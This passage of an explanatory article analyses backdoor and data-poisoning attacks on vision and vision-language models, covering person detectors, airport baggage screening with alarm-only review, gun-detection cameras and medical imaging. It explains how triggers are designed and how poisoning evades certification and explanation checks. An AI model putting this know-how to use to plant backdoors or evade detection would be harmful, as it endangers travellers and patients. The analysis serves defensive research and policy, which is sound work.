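| CIS-BA | Person under an umbrella | Control of annotations | 95–100% of frames | Nine videos, up to 17 metres |
| *Phantom* | Person overlapping a car | Control of training | 82–97% on image datasets | Image files; outdoor demonstrations without a rate |
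| DETOUR | Mug | Control of training | 99% of images for one class | Pictures pasted into image files |

The published figures don't show that any of these attacks is better than the others, because each group used different detectors, scenes and measures.

### Cameras that record something other than light

An ordinary camera records the light that surfaces reflect, so a printed picture can be a trigger. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off and turns it into a greyscale image whose brightness depends mainly on temperature. Ink at the same temperature as the cloth around it would hardly show in that image, so a printed T-shirt would probably be useless as a trigger.

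*Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses triggers based on temperature, and Ma and colleagues describe it as the first backdoor attack on a thermal detector. Its poisoning rate was around 20 per cent, about seven times that of the T-shirt attack. Ma and colleagues consider this and other earlier attacks on detectors preliminary because they were mostly digital or lacked thorough video tests. A temperature difference is also harder to maintain than a colour, since objects warm or cool to match their surroundings.

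X-ray scanners record how much radiation passes through everything in its path. If one object lets through 50 per cent and another behind it lets through 40 per cent, the two together let through 20 per cent, and their shapes overlap in the image. The image depends on thickness and material, and software colours it on the operator's screen to indicate the type of material. It shows no surface colour and almost no printed patterns.

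In other respects, imaging conditions vary less for an X-ray scanner than for a street camera. The scanner has its own radiation source, so daylight doesn't matter, and bags pass at a nearly constant distance. Most of the variation comes from how objects lie in the bag and what overlaps them. The T-shirt videos are therefore weak evidence for or against physical triggers working on baggage scanners, and only tests on X-ray images can settle the question.

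### From a share of frames to one attempt

Most of these video experiments report the share of frames in which the detector missed someone, not how often an intruder would get past the camera undetected. At 60 frames per second, a ten-second walk produces 600 frames. If the detector missed the person in 99 per cent of frames and the errors were independent, the chance of avoiding detection in all 600 would be 0.99^600, or about 0.2 per cent. Errors actually cluster at certain distances and angles, so the chance is much higher, but it can still be well below 99 per cent.

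The video-by-video results of Ma and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The table treats each of the 16 videos in their averages as one attempt and shows the number in which the detector missed the wearer in every counted frame.

| Detector | Average share of frames missed | Videos with no detection at all |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 99% | 12 of 16 |
| YOLOv4 | 99% | 9 of 16 |
| YOLOv3 | 98% | 11 of 16 |
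| Faster R-CNN, attacker controls training | 94% | 4 of 16 |
| CenterNet, after retraining | 79% | 4 of 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, poisoned data only | 14% | 0 of 16 |

An attacker's chances can depend as much on the owner's alarm rule as on the backdoor. If a single detection raises the alarm, an attack that works in 98 or 99 per cent of frames succeeds in only 56 to 75 per cent of these attempts. If the alarm sounds only after a person has been detected in many consecutive frames, a few stray detections won't set it off, and the attack is much more likely to succeed.

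Even these counts are uncertain, because the thousands of frames come from a small number of scenes, most 6 to 14 seconds long, with the same shirt. Even if an attack had worked in all 16 videos, and the videos were a random sample of real attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 17 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The videos were not a random sample, because the researchers chose the scenes and the people knew where the camera was. The attack worked perfectly against all four detectors in two further videos, filmed in crowded indoor spaces among people unaware of the experiment, but the wearer was within 4 metres of the camera and almost directly facing it.

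A system that takes one image per item, such as a single-view baggage scanner, avoids the problem of repeated frames. The share of test images on which the attack works is then a direct estimate of its chance of success per attempt, provided the test images resemble those the system will take in use.

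## Security screening and weapon detection

In April 2024, the software at US airport checkpoints could detect explosives in a bag and draw a red box around them, but Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers had to spot guns, knives and other prohibited items themselves, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024).

Newer screening software also searches for prohibited items, which European regulators call automated prohibited items detection (APID). Security World Market's *New technological advancements in luggage screening powered by AI* lists firearms, knives, scissors, axes, grenades and ammunition among the things the software can identify. A disappearance attack would stop the software from raising an alarm for a weapon. Whether the weapon then gets past the checkpoint depends mostly on whether a person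 also looks at the image.

### How the software reached checkpoints

The TSA wanted help because its officers review so many images. David Pekoske, then head of the agency, told a congressional subcommittee in 2024 that a busy summer day might bring 3.1 million passengers and well over 6 million images. CDO Magazine's *TSA to Use AI to Detect Prohibited Items at US Airports* quotes him saying that constant review "can be very fatiguing". The agency had tested a prohibited-item algorithm at Las Vegas airport some years earlier. American Security Today's *S&T Funded Weapons-Detection Algorithm Studied at LV Intl Airport* describes the algorithm as a complement to officers' procedures that could later reduce officers' direct involvement.

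Frankfurt Airport began using the software regularly in January 2026. In *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, Fraport, the airport's operator, calls the deployment a first in Europe and says the software runs on more than 50 scanners in all the terminals. The scanners, made by Smiths Detection, use computed tomography (CT), which X-rays a bag from many angles and combines the results into a three-dimensional image. Frankfurt has roughly 160 security lanes, according to Fraport's *Frankfurt is the World’s First Airport to Regularly Use Walk-Through Scanners*.

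Fraport started under a German national certification, before the software had passed the European evaluation. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, runs that evaluation and publishes a list of the products that meet its standards. On the July 2026 list, ECAC (2026) names two developers of prohibited-item software:

| Developer | Scanners | Date of ECAC's notification | Standard met |
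|---|---|---|---|
| SeeTrue | Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT | 7 January 2026 | 1 |
| Smiths Detection | Its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX | 10 April 2026 | 1 |

In the United States, the evidence comes mainly from suppliers. SeeTrue (2026) announced on 7 July that the TSA had certified its software for use with the ConneCT scanner. The company says it first installed the software in Indianapolis, in lanes for travellers the TSA has vetted in advance, and then at other airports that served the football World Cup. In August, the trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today reported that the TSA had also certified Smiths Detection's software.

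Prohibited-item software could spread quickly because many airports already have the scanners. *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits* (AFAR) reports a TSA count of 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports in early July 2026. Most of them may not run the software yet. But when many scanners run the same model, one backdoor affects them all, which makes the model a more attractive target than any single checkpoint.

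### When people see only the alarms

The European Union permits alarm-only review, in which officers see only the images that raised an alarm, through a single "or" in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which has applied since April 2023. It distinguishes two kinds of scanner:

- With ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view every image.
- With an explosive detection system, a scanner that raises its own alarm for explosives, either a screener must view the image or APID software must analyse it.

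A screener still has to resolve every alarm from the APID software. The regulation has no similar requirement for bags that don't trigger an alarm. The same choice applies to the belongings of airport staff and other non-passengers.

Suppliers promote alarm-only review as a main benefit of the software. Airport Suppliers' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening* describes how the software lets operators "bypass routine image review" and deal only with bags that need intervention. If the software raised an alarm on one in ten of 6 million daily images, officers would review about 600,000.

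It is unclear how many checkpoints already work this way. Passenger Terminal Today reports that Smiths Detection's software has approval for alarm-only workflows, but an airport with that approval can still show officers every image. Fraport says that the software helps staff evaluate images and that staff make the final decisions, which would fit either procedure.

The TSA has been testing alarm-only review in the field. In June 2026, SeeTrue announced that the agency had assessed its "Image on Alarm Only" system at Nashville's airport, after laboratory tests and an earlier demonstration in Las Vegas. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a U.S. working paper for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, also describes the country's plans. It argues that better detection and fewer false alarms let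 officers "focus on alarmed bags", while people remain responsible for complex or ambiguous cases, but a weapon that a backdoor hides from the software would not appear as an ambiguous case.

### A worked case

The following figures are invented. Suppose a backdoored detector catches 90 per cent of ordinary weapons, as a clean detector would, but only 5 per cent of weapons that arrive with the trigger. Officers spot 80 per cent of the weapons in the images they view. Whenever the software or an officer detects a weapon, a search of the bag finds it.

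If officers view every image, a weapon with the trigger gets through only when the software and the officer both miss it:

0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, or 19 per cent

When officers review only alarms, they never check the 95 per cent of weapons carrying the trigger that cause no alarm, so all of those get through. The share that gets through would be slightly higher if officers also wrongly dismissed some alarms.

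| Procedure | Ordinary weapons that get through | Weapons with the trigger that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone, no software | 20% | 20% |
| Software, and officers view every image | 2% | 19% |
| Alarm-only review | 10% | at least 95% |

Most of the danger from a compromised detector comes from removing the officers who view the images. If officers still view every image as carefully as before, a checkpoint with even a badly compromised detector has a miss rate of 19 per cent, compared with 20 per cent with no software.

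The table also shows why an airport might reasonably choose alarm-only review. Without a backdoor, it misses half as many weapons as officers working alone. Even with the backdoor, it misses fewer overall as long as fewer than about 12 per cent of all weapons carry the trigger (at 12 per cent, 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 95 is about 20). But this count gives equal weight to a forgotten penknife and a gun that someone meant to smuggle, and the people who know the trigger are the ones who planned to bring a weapon.

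The gap widens for a group that uses the backdoor repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, the chance that five weapons in a row get through is about 77 per cent when officers view only the images that trigger an alarm, and about 1 in 4,000 when they view every image.

The calculation assumes that officers find the software's misses as easily as other weapons. This is probably too optimistic for ordinary misses, because a knife lying edge-on in a crowded bag is hard for both officers and software to detect. The true figure in the middle row is therefore likely to be above 2 per cent. However, a weapon that a backdoor hides from the software may be easy for an officer to see.

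### What officers do when the software is silent

The 19 per cent figure also depends on officers searching just as hard when the software has found nothing. If they spot only half of the weapons in those images, 47.5 per cent of the triggered weapons get through. If they always accept the software's result, 95 per cent do.

The experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues can't provide a figure for this calculation because its simulated aid never missed a target. A direct test would give screeners an aid that almost always works, let them get used to it over weeks, and then have it miss a visible gun. *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook funded by the US aviation regulator, lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the risks airports should manage.

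Weapons are rare at checkpoints, which makes the officer's task even harder. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers, who weren't professional screeners, to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

The better the software is at finding weapons, the rarer they are among the bags it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 bags contain a weapon, and the software flags 90 of them along with a tenth of the harmless bags. The other 10 weapons are then spread among about 90,000 unflagged bags, or one in 9,000. An officer viewing images of those bags could work for weeks without finding a weapon, and would have good reason to trust the software. Airports already insert stored images of threats to keep officers alert,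 and inserting them into the images of unflagged bags might help.

In the same example, about one alarmed bag in 110 contains a weapon. Officers who review only alarmed bags have fewer images to check and see real weapons far more often, so they may well judge those bags better. But alarm-only review doesn't help detect weapons in bags that caused no alarm.

### Explosives detection, body scanners and random searches

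A checkpoint has several layers, and a backdoor in one does not necessarily affect the others. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security describes the TSA's approach as a combination of technology and services for screening passengers and their bags (DHS OIG, 2021).

The European Commission allows prohibited-item detection (APID) software only in combination with an explosive detection system, which must also raise an alarm when an object prevents it from examining part of a bag. The explosives system makes no difference for a knife, but it can catch a bomb that backdoored APID software misses. If it catches 90 per cent of bombs, and its misses are independent of the software's, a bomb that the software misses 95 per cent of the time would get past both in 9.5 per cent of cases.

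Whether the scanner and the automated prohibited items detection (APID) software are independent depends on who supplies them. Smiths Detection makes both the scanner and the APID software on the European Civil Aviation Conference's list, so a dishonest insider there might be able to tamper with both. SeeTrue's software runs on other companies' scanners, so an attacker who wanted to disable both layers would probably have to compromise two firms. However, using a second supplier also gives another company access to the checkpoint, which is a drawback if tampering with either layer is enough for an attack to succeed.

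**Body scanners** examine the passenger, not the bag, so they add protection only when someone carries the weapon on their person. They can also depend on machine learning. Fraport says the 100 new body scanners it announced for Frankfurt use "AI-based algorithms". These scanners come from a different manufacturer, Rohde & Schwarz, but they could in principle have a backdoor of their own.

Random searches don't depend on the software's output. If officers searched by hand a random 10 per cent of the bags that raised no alarm, and found every weapon in them, the share of weapons carrying the trigger that got through would fall from 95 per cent under alarm-only review to 85.5 per cent. The reduction for a single attempt is modest, but nobody carrying a weapon could be sure of passing.

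If screeners review only the bags that trigger an alarm, random search is the main remaining way to find a gun or knife in a bag the system reports as safe. The numbers are much less worrying for bombs.

### How strong the evidence is for baggage scanners

No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in an X-ray or CT baggage detector. The nearest evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause errors in a model nobody has tampered with. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) showed that an object placed in luggage can make detectors, including one in a commercial inspection system, fail to recognise prohibited items.

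*X-Adv* describes a setting in which detection software assists human inspectors, who may still notice a weapon in the image that the software has missed. This safeguard exists wherever officers view every image, as EU rules require with ordinary X-ray equipment. Under alarm-only review, officers don't see the image when an attack succeeds, because the software raises no alarm.

Baggage detectors are unlikely to be immune to backdoors. The *X-Adv* experiments used both one-stage and two-stage detectors, and other researchers have used backdoors to hide people and traffic signs from the same broad types. How well a backdoor would work on baggage scans is less certain. Triggers that worked on cameras may be useless in X-ray images, which don't show surface colour. CT software may also analyse a three-dimensional image, while the experiments on people and signs used flat pictures.

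Weapons can be very rare in the training data. In SIXray, a public collection of X-ray images from subway stations, fewer than 1 per cent of the images contain prohibited items. A few altered weapon images could therefore have a large influence on what a detector learns, but they would also be easier to find.

Developers are trying to make up for the shortage with synthetic images. The US working paper at ICAO describes a TSA pilot that trains algorithms on synthetic images of baggage containing test objects. FedScoop reports that the Department of Homeland Security hired a company called Cignal to produce a dataset that includes 250 X-ray images resembling those from TSA scanners. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with these images, and one person could inspect them all in an afternoon. But as synthetic collections grow, developers also have to trust the people who produce them.

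### What certification tests

Certification mainly establishes that a product detects what it should under test conditions. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes a laboratory programme designed to measure technical performance the same way at every participating test centre. Six countries contribute, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and the TSA joined as an associated authority in June 2025.

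Each member state's aviation security authority is responsible for approving equipment. ECAC expressly says that its own evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, though suppliers often call a good result "ECAC certification", as SeeTrue did in January 2026. The result still carries legal weight, because the European Commission treats equipment that passes as automatically eligible for approval and for the "EU Stamp", a mark that newly installed equipment must have or be awaiting. The UK government's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* also refers to performance standards and to test centres that ECAC recognises.

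The backdoored detector in the worked case detects 90 per cent of ordinary weapons, so it would score the same in a performance test as one without a backdoor.

ECAC's results apply only to the exact configuration it tested. The entry for SeeTrue lists the detection algorithm's version number, 41.11.0, and the part numbers of the trays. This detail has some security value, because an airport can check whether it is running an evaluated version. But ECAC notes that the manufacturer provides the configuration details. A matching version number also doesn't prove that a scanner has the same file the laboratory tested, because someone could replace the model without changing the number.

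Updates raise a similar problem. The Smiths Detection entry lists two algorithm versions and a configuration change, dated 20 May 2026, that ECAC's management group accepted as not affecting detection. This procedure makes sense for ordinary changes, since repeating every laboratory test for a new tray would be wasteful. But when a model is altered, judging its normal detection performance would not show how it behaves when a trigger is present.

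According to an ICAO working paper, the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security are developing a strategy to check whether algorithms "focus on actual threats and not irrelevant details". A backdoor trigger is one such irrelevant detail, but testers who examined only ordinary images would not see the model respond to it. The paper also calls for secure, properly documented training data, which would make poisoning harder.

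The TSA's paper, ECAC's public pages and the Commission's 2023 regulation don't mention tampered models or hidden triggers, so an outsider has no evidence that anyone checks for them. Such checks may still exist. The regulation refers to three standards for APID software but leaves the detailed requirements to a separate, unpublished decision, and authorities have good reasons to keep some tests secret.

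### Why the EU AI Act has little direct effect

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and the manipulation of pretrained components. On a plain reading, this covers most ways to plant a backdoor.

However, most of the Act doesn't apply directly to airport security equipment. Section B of its Annex I lists older EU laws that have their own approval systems, including Regulation 300/2008 on civil aviation security. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI systems in products that those laws cover, and Article 15 isn't one of them.

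The Act applies to such equipment indirectly, through Article 102, which adds a sentence to Article 4(3) of the aviation regulation, the provision the Commission used for its 2023 rules on APID software. Under the added sentence, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including those in Article 15, when it adopts new technical specifications or approval procedures for security equipment that uses AI.

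This obligation falls on the Commission, not the scanner's manufacturer, and "take into account" is weaker than "comply with". The Commission also wrote the 2023 rules before the Act existed. A duty to protect airport software against backdoors would therefore have to come from later aviation rules.

### Guns on camera

Schools and other public buildings use a different kind of weapon detection, in which software searches security camera video for visible guns. These systems are designed so that staff review only the footage the software flags, because few buildings have enough staff to watch every camera. There is usually no bag search or body scan to catch a gun the software misses.

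A shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is an example of an ordinary miss by gun-detection software. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria and then himself. The school's cameras were connected to software from Omnilert, which raised no alarm for his pistol. The school district said the gun was not close enough to a camera for the software to recognise it. The software later responded to the guns of arriving police officers.

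No backdoor was involved, and the district's explanation is plausible. With the camera from the earlier example, which has a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a pistol 20 cm long would appear 20 pixels wide at 15 metres. If the detector shrank the frame from 1,920 to 416 pixels, only about 4 pixels would be left, and a hand might cover some of them. (These are not measurements from the school.)

A weapon detection system's records would look much the same whether it missed a gun through ordinary error or because of a backdoor, since neither would produce an alert. Investigators would need the video, which they could run through a second detector from an unrelated supplier. If that detector also missed the gun, the most likely cause would be a poor view. If it found the gun easily, they would have a reason to examine the first model more closely, although an ordinary weakness in that model could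 also explain the difference.

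## Medical imaging

In medical imaging, the hazard is a disease. Unlike a smuggler, the patient is usually harmed when the system misses it, so someone else has to get the trigger into the image. A radiographer can place a marker next to the patient, the scanner's software can alter the image while building it, a processing program can change it afterwards, or someone with access to the hospital's image archive can change the stored file.

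Like smugglers, a few patients want something to go undetected. A pilot with a heart condition may lose a licence if a doctor finds it, and an applicant for life insurance may pay less if a scan looks normal. Most of these patients, however, control little more than what they wear to the examination.

### Motives and the direction of the error

Some people have a financial motive to falsify diagnoses. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) name insurers, doctors whose pay depends on the diagnosis, and companies that want approval for a drug or device. They also cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3 to 15 per cent of the $3.3 trillion the United States spends on health care each year, or roughly $100 billion to $500 billion.

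Much of this fraud would require the model to report a disease the patient doesn't have, because a clinic can't bill for treating a healthy person. *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) describes the same kind of error, with healthy people using a manipulated model's output to deceive insurance companies.

A false "healthy" result would help an insurer that wants grounds to refuse a claim, or a saboteur who wants to harm patients or discredit a hospital. It could also help a company whose drug trial uses software to measure tumours on scans, but only if the trigger appeared mainly on scans of patients who had received the drug, and a blinded trial hides which patients those are. These motives are plausible, but none of the works discussed here reports a backdoor being used against patients.

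### Why not simply edit the image?

Someone who can add a trigger to a stored scan can often erase the tumour instead. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues demonstrated this in *CT-GAN* (2019) with software that removed lung cancers from CT scans. Radiologists who didn't know about the tampering judged 94 per cent of those scans to be free of cancer. Erasing a tumour can therefore fool radiologists as well as software, whereas a backdoor leaves the tumour visible to any radiologist.

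The objection is strongest against triggers that require a change to every image file. It is weaker when the trigger is a physical mark, because making the mark requires no access to the archive. A backdoor also leaves the disease in the image, so a later investigator would see a genuine scan and might take the misreading for an ordinary error. Editing a scan is a simpler way to harm one patient, but a backdoor makes more sense for someone who supplies a model to many hospitals, particularly if the model reports some scans without a radiologist.

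### A black square on a chest X-ray

Nwadike and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. One X-ray can show several findings, so the model gives each finding its own probability. The researchers added a small black square to 40 per cent of the training images, a far larger share than an outsider could normally poison. They labelled those images as showing one chosen disease and none of the other 13 findings.

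The attack therefore made the model report the chosen finding in healthy people and in people with other diseases. It did not make anyone appear healthy, but it could still hide a real illness. If the chosen finding were an enlarged heart, a patient with a collapsed lung would appear to have only an enlarged heart. To get a clean report, an attacker would have to label all 14 findings as absent, which Nwadike and colleagues did not try.

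The main measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Here a "case" is one finding on one image, and cases from all 14 findings are pooled. The table shows the highest values reached during training for a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels.

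| Images | Labels used to check the answers | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | True findings | 0.846 | 0.851 |
| With the trigger | Attacker's labels | 0.852 | 1.000 |
| With the trigger | True findings | 0.848 | 0.704 |

The first row shows what the hospital would see, and there the backdoored model looks no worse than the clean one. In the last row, lower values are better for the attacker. The attack's weakest result was an AUROC of 0.704, and its strongest was 0.539, which is close to guessing.

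AUROC measures how well the scores are ordered, not how many patients with a given disease the model would miss at a hospital's alarm threshold. The second row also needs careful interpretation, because the clean model scored 0.852 against the attacker's labels without having learned them. The clearest comparison is how often each model gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 90 per cent on triggered images without that disease. This share peaked at 99.8 per cent for the backdoored model and 27 per cent for the clean one.

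The trigger also worked when the researchers put it in random places. Using it more often made discovery more likely. The model's overall AUROC was as high as 0.852 when one test image in 1,000 carried the trigger, but at most 0.761 when one in ten did. A hospital might notice that drop if it checked the results against confirmed diagnoses.

### A trigger spread across the whole image

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) spreads the trigger over the entire image by working with its frequencies, instead of placing a black square in one spot. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its light and dark bands lie).

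The attack mixes the amplitudes of the broadest waves in the scan with those of an unrelated photograph and leaves every phase unchanged. Phase carries most of the information about shapes, so organs and tumours keep their outlines and the altered image looks close to the original. Keeping the outlines matters for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, for instance as kidney or tumour, because a patch covers some of those pixels and warping moves them.

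| Task | Change caused by the trigger | Attack success rate | From disease to "healthy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Any lesion to one chosen type | Over 99% of images | Yes, if the chosen type is harmless |
| Kidney CT scans | Tumour to kidney tissue | 71% of tumour pixels | Yes |
| Endoscopy video | Image fault to instrument | 17% of boxes | No disease involved |

In the main skin test, the target type was actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other seven types as the target. The success rate was 99.5 per cent when the target was an ordinary mole. They don't give a separate figure for melanomas, but if a tenth of the images were melanomas and every failure was one, the model would still have labelled 95 per cent of the melanomas as moles.

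The kidney result is harder to translate into missed tumours. If a model relabels 71 per cent of a tumour's pixels, 29 per cent remain, and a doctor may still see a small tumour in the software's output. If the remaining part keeps the tumour's shape, a tumour 4 cm across would appear about 2.6 cm across, because width is proportional to the cube root of volume. An error of that size could affect treatment, or make a drug in a trial look effective.

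Some of those pixels would have been mislabelled even without the attack. The clean model's tumour outlines overlapped the true ones by only 56 per cent, measured as intersection over union, and Feng and colleagues don't report how many tumour pixels it labelled as kidney. But the trigger lowered the backdoored model's overlap from 55 to 21 per cent.

The poisoning rate was 10 per cent for skin lesions and 30 per cent for kidneys. The attacker also had to control training to make the trigger specific. Blending in other photographs activated the skin backdoor 83 per cent of the time without extra training and 7 per cent with it. Because a program must alter each image to add this trigger, the objection about editing fully applies, unless the attacker controls the scanner's or the hospital's processing software, which could add the trigger automatically.

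### Healthy scans that become tumours

Nikulins and colleagues tested three triggers at a reported poisoning rate of 10 per cent. Two were for slices of brain MRI scans from the BraTS collection, and one was for skin photographs from the ISIC archive. All three attacks caused false diagnoses of disease.

| Images | Trigger | Change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | Tiny brightness change in the black background | No tumour to tumour | 100% |
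| Brain MRI | Slight warping of the image | No tumour to tumour | 96% |
| Skin lesions | Pen mark | Benign to malignant | 96% |

The background trigger reached 100 per cent on three different network designs. Nikulins and colleagues argue that such a trigger is easy to learn because medical images are unusually uniform. The same simplicity can make the trigger fragile, and they warn that normalisation, a routine step that rescales an image's brightness, can erase it.

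These results are weak evidence about how well a backdoor can hide a tumour. A healthy slice contains nothing that contradicts the label "tumour", but to call a tumour "healthy", a model must learn that the trigger outweighs visible disease. The kidney experiment suggests that training can teach this rule, though the success rate may be lower. In the earlier experiments on ordinary photographs, detectors also learned to report nonexistent objects more easily than to overlook real ones.

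Pen marks are a realistic trigger because doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a lesion. The researchers found 335 photographs with such marks, 294 of benign lesions and 41 of malignant ones, and labelled them all malignant. These photographs made up 10 per cent of the malignant class and 5 per cent of the 6,700 images in the experiment.

Training on the original, correct labels could also be risky, even with equal numbers of benign and malignant images overall. Since 88 per cent of the marked lesions were benign, the model might learn that a pen mark indicates a harmless lesion, and then clear a melanoma that a worried doctor had circled. This would be a natural trojan, a backdoor-like weakness that a model learns from ordinary data without an attacker. Nikulins and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a ruler, a hair or a black border occurs mostly in one class and the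 model relies on it rather than on the disease.

### Explanation maps as a check

Hospitals could look for backdoors with explanation maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Nwadike and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make such maps for a chest X-ray. The map highlighted the middle of the lungs until they added the trigger, a square in the centre of the image, which shifted the highlighted area to the breastbone beneath it. A map taken from the middle of the network located the square more precisely than one from its last layers. A radiologist who saw that the model had diagnosed a lung disease from a spot on the breastbone would have reason to doubt the diagnosis.

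The paper shows this for a single X-ray at three stages of training. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine triggers placed where a doctor would expect to see disease. If the square lay on a suspicious shadow in the lung, the map might look reasonable.

In later tests on skin images by Feng and colleagues, Grad-CAM exposed three older kinds of trigger but not the frequency trigger, for which it produced maps resembling those of a clean model. That trigger is spread across the whole image, so the model doesn't have to rely on any one region.

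Nikulins and colleagues compared three kinds of map that show which parts of an image a model relies on. All three highlighted the pen marks used as one trigger. For the background trigger, only a simple saliency map, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the answer, showed the model relying on the background. The other two, including a variant of Grad-CAM, highlighted other areas. For the warping trigger, the results were too unstable to separate the trigger's influence from that of the brain tissue.

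One example is more useful to a hospital, which wouldn't know the trigger. On a scan with a real tumour and no trigger, the saliency map still highlighted the black background. An inspector could notice this, although a model can also rely on the background for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a scan that influenced the software's answer, are probably least helpful when the false answer is "normal". A doctor can compare the location of a false tumour with the map, but a false "normal" gives no location to compare. Nobody will look at the map anyway if the software has already filed the scan as normal.

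### Models that read both images and text

Newer medical models combine images with language. Some generate a description of a scan, and others compare the scan with phrases such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia" and return the closest match.

In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a model that writes reports. They trained it on 2,000 chest X-rays with descriptions generated by GPT-4. The trigger resembled the letter that radiographers use to mark the patient's left side, and it made the model end its report with a recommendation for a fictional medicine. The attack worked on 98 per cent of 50 test images. The recommendation also appeared in 2 per cent of reports on images without the trigger.

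With so few images, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to almost 100 per cent. The attack falsified only the treatment advice and left the description of the X-ray essentially the same, so it didn't turn disease into "healthy" or the reverse. If the scan was normal, as in the published example, a doctor who read the whole report could notice that the advice contradicted the description.

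The same paper describes a second type of attack, which comes closer to making a model report danger as safe. It replaces one word with another whenever the first would appear in the model's description of an image. In a driving test, it made a model describe red traffic lights as green in all 50 images. Yuan and colleagues did not try it on medical reports, where changing "present" to "absent" could hide a disease while leaving the rest of the text plausible.

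BAPLe, an attack published in 2024, puts the backdoor in a learned prompt, as TrAP does for object detectors, and leaves the large model unchanged. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on four medical models with three collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue samples. They used only 32 training images per class and poisoned 5 per cent of them, equivalent to fewer than two per class. So few poisoned images were enough because the attacker controls the training and adjusts the trigger and the prompt together.

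The attack succeeded on 99 to 100 per cent of triggered X-rays and 82 to 98 per cent of triggered tissue images. Khan and colleagues made each class the target in turn and averaged the results, so the figures combine changes from disease to "healthy", from "healthy" to disease, and from one disease to another. This hardly matters for the X-rays, because if a collection had four classes and an average of 99.6 per cent, the rate for "healthy" couldn't be below 98.4 per cent. An average of 82 per cent is much less informative, because with two classes the rate for one of them could be as low as 64 per cent.

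These models were also far from ready for clinical use on some tasks. On one X-ray collection, one model answered correctly only 35 per cent of the time with a clean prompt, and another 59 per cent. The attack lowered the second model's accuracy to 47 per cent, a drop that a hospital would probably notice if it tested the prompt.

Khan and colleagues then moved the backdoored prompts and triggers from one model to another without further training. On BioMedCLIP, a prompt made for MedCLIP had an attack success rate less than 10 percentage points below that of an attack trained directly on BioMedCLIP. Transfer from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP was much weaker. A hospital that downloads a shared prompt therefore can't assume that its own choice of model will disable a backdoor. Learning a replacement prompt from clean images reduced the attack success rate from 99.6 to 5 per cent in the best case,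 but only from 95.5 to 67 per cent in the worst.

### What an insider could do with a few hundred images

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that an insider could poison a medical model with 100 to 500 examples, regardless of the training set's size. Their article combines results from 41 earlier studies with eight invented scenarios, and its most alarming claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

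| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned images give a success rate of 70 to 95% in image networks | Laboratory studies, mostly on standard collections of everyday images |
| About 250 images among a million could make a model miss pneumonia in particular groups of patients | Hypothetical scenario |
| Hospitals would take 6 to 12 months or longer to discover an attack | Expert judgement |
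| One compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions | Hypothetical scenario |

The pneumonia scenario is a clear example of disease being reported as healthy, but nobody has carried it out. Abtahi and colleagues say explicitly that their scenarios are not documented incidents and that the detection delays come from expert judgement. They are less careful in their summary, which lists the delays among the empirical findings.

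Their calculation for why a large dataset offers no protection is also incomplete. They point out that a model trained for three to five passes over the data processes 250 poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times. But it also processes every clean image three to five times, so the proportion stays the same. Better support comes from the experimental results they report, in which networks trained on 10,000 and on a million images both needed roughly 200 to 400 poisoned examples. None of the medical experiments described above tested this by varying the dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

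The scenarios are more useful for identifying who has access. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators all handle images or labels in their jobs. In one example, a hospital contributes 20,000 images to a shared set of a million, and 250 of the hospital's images are poisoned. Those 250 are 0.025 per cent of the shared set but 1.25 per cent of the hospital's contribution. An inspector who checked 200 random images from each hospital could expect to find two or three poisoned ones in this hospital's sample, if the alterations or false labels were recognisable.
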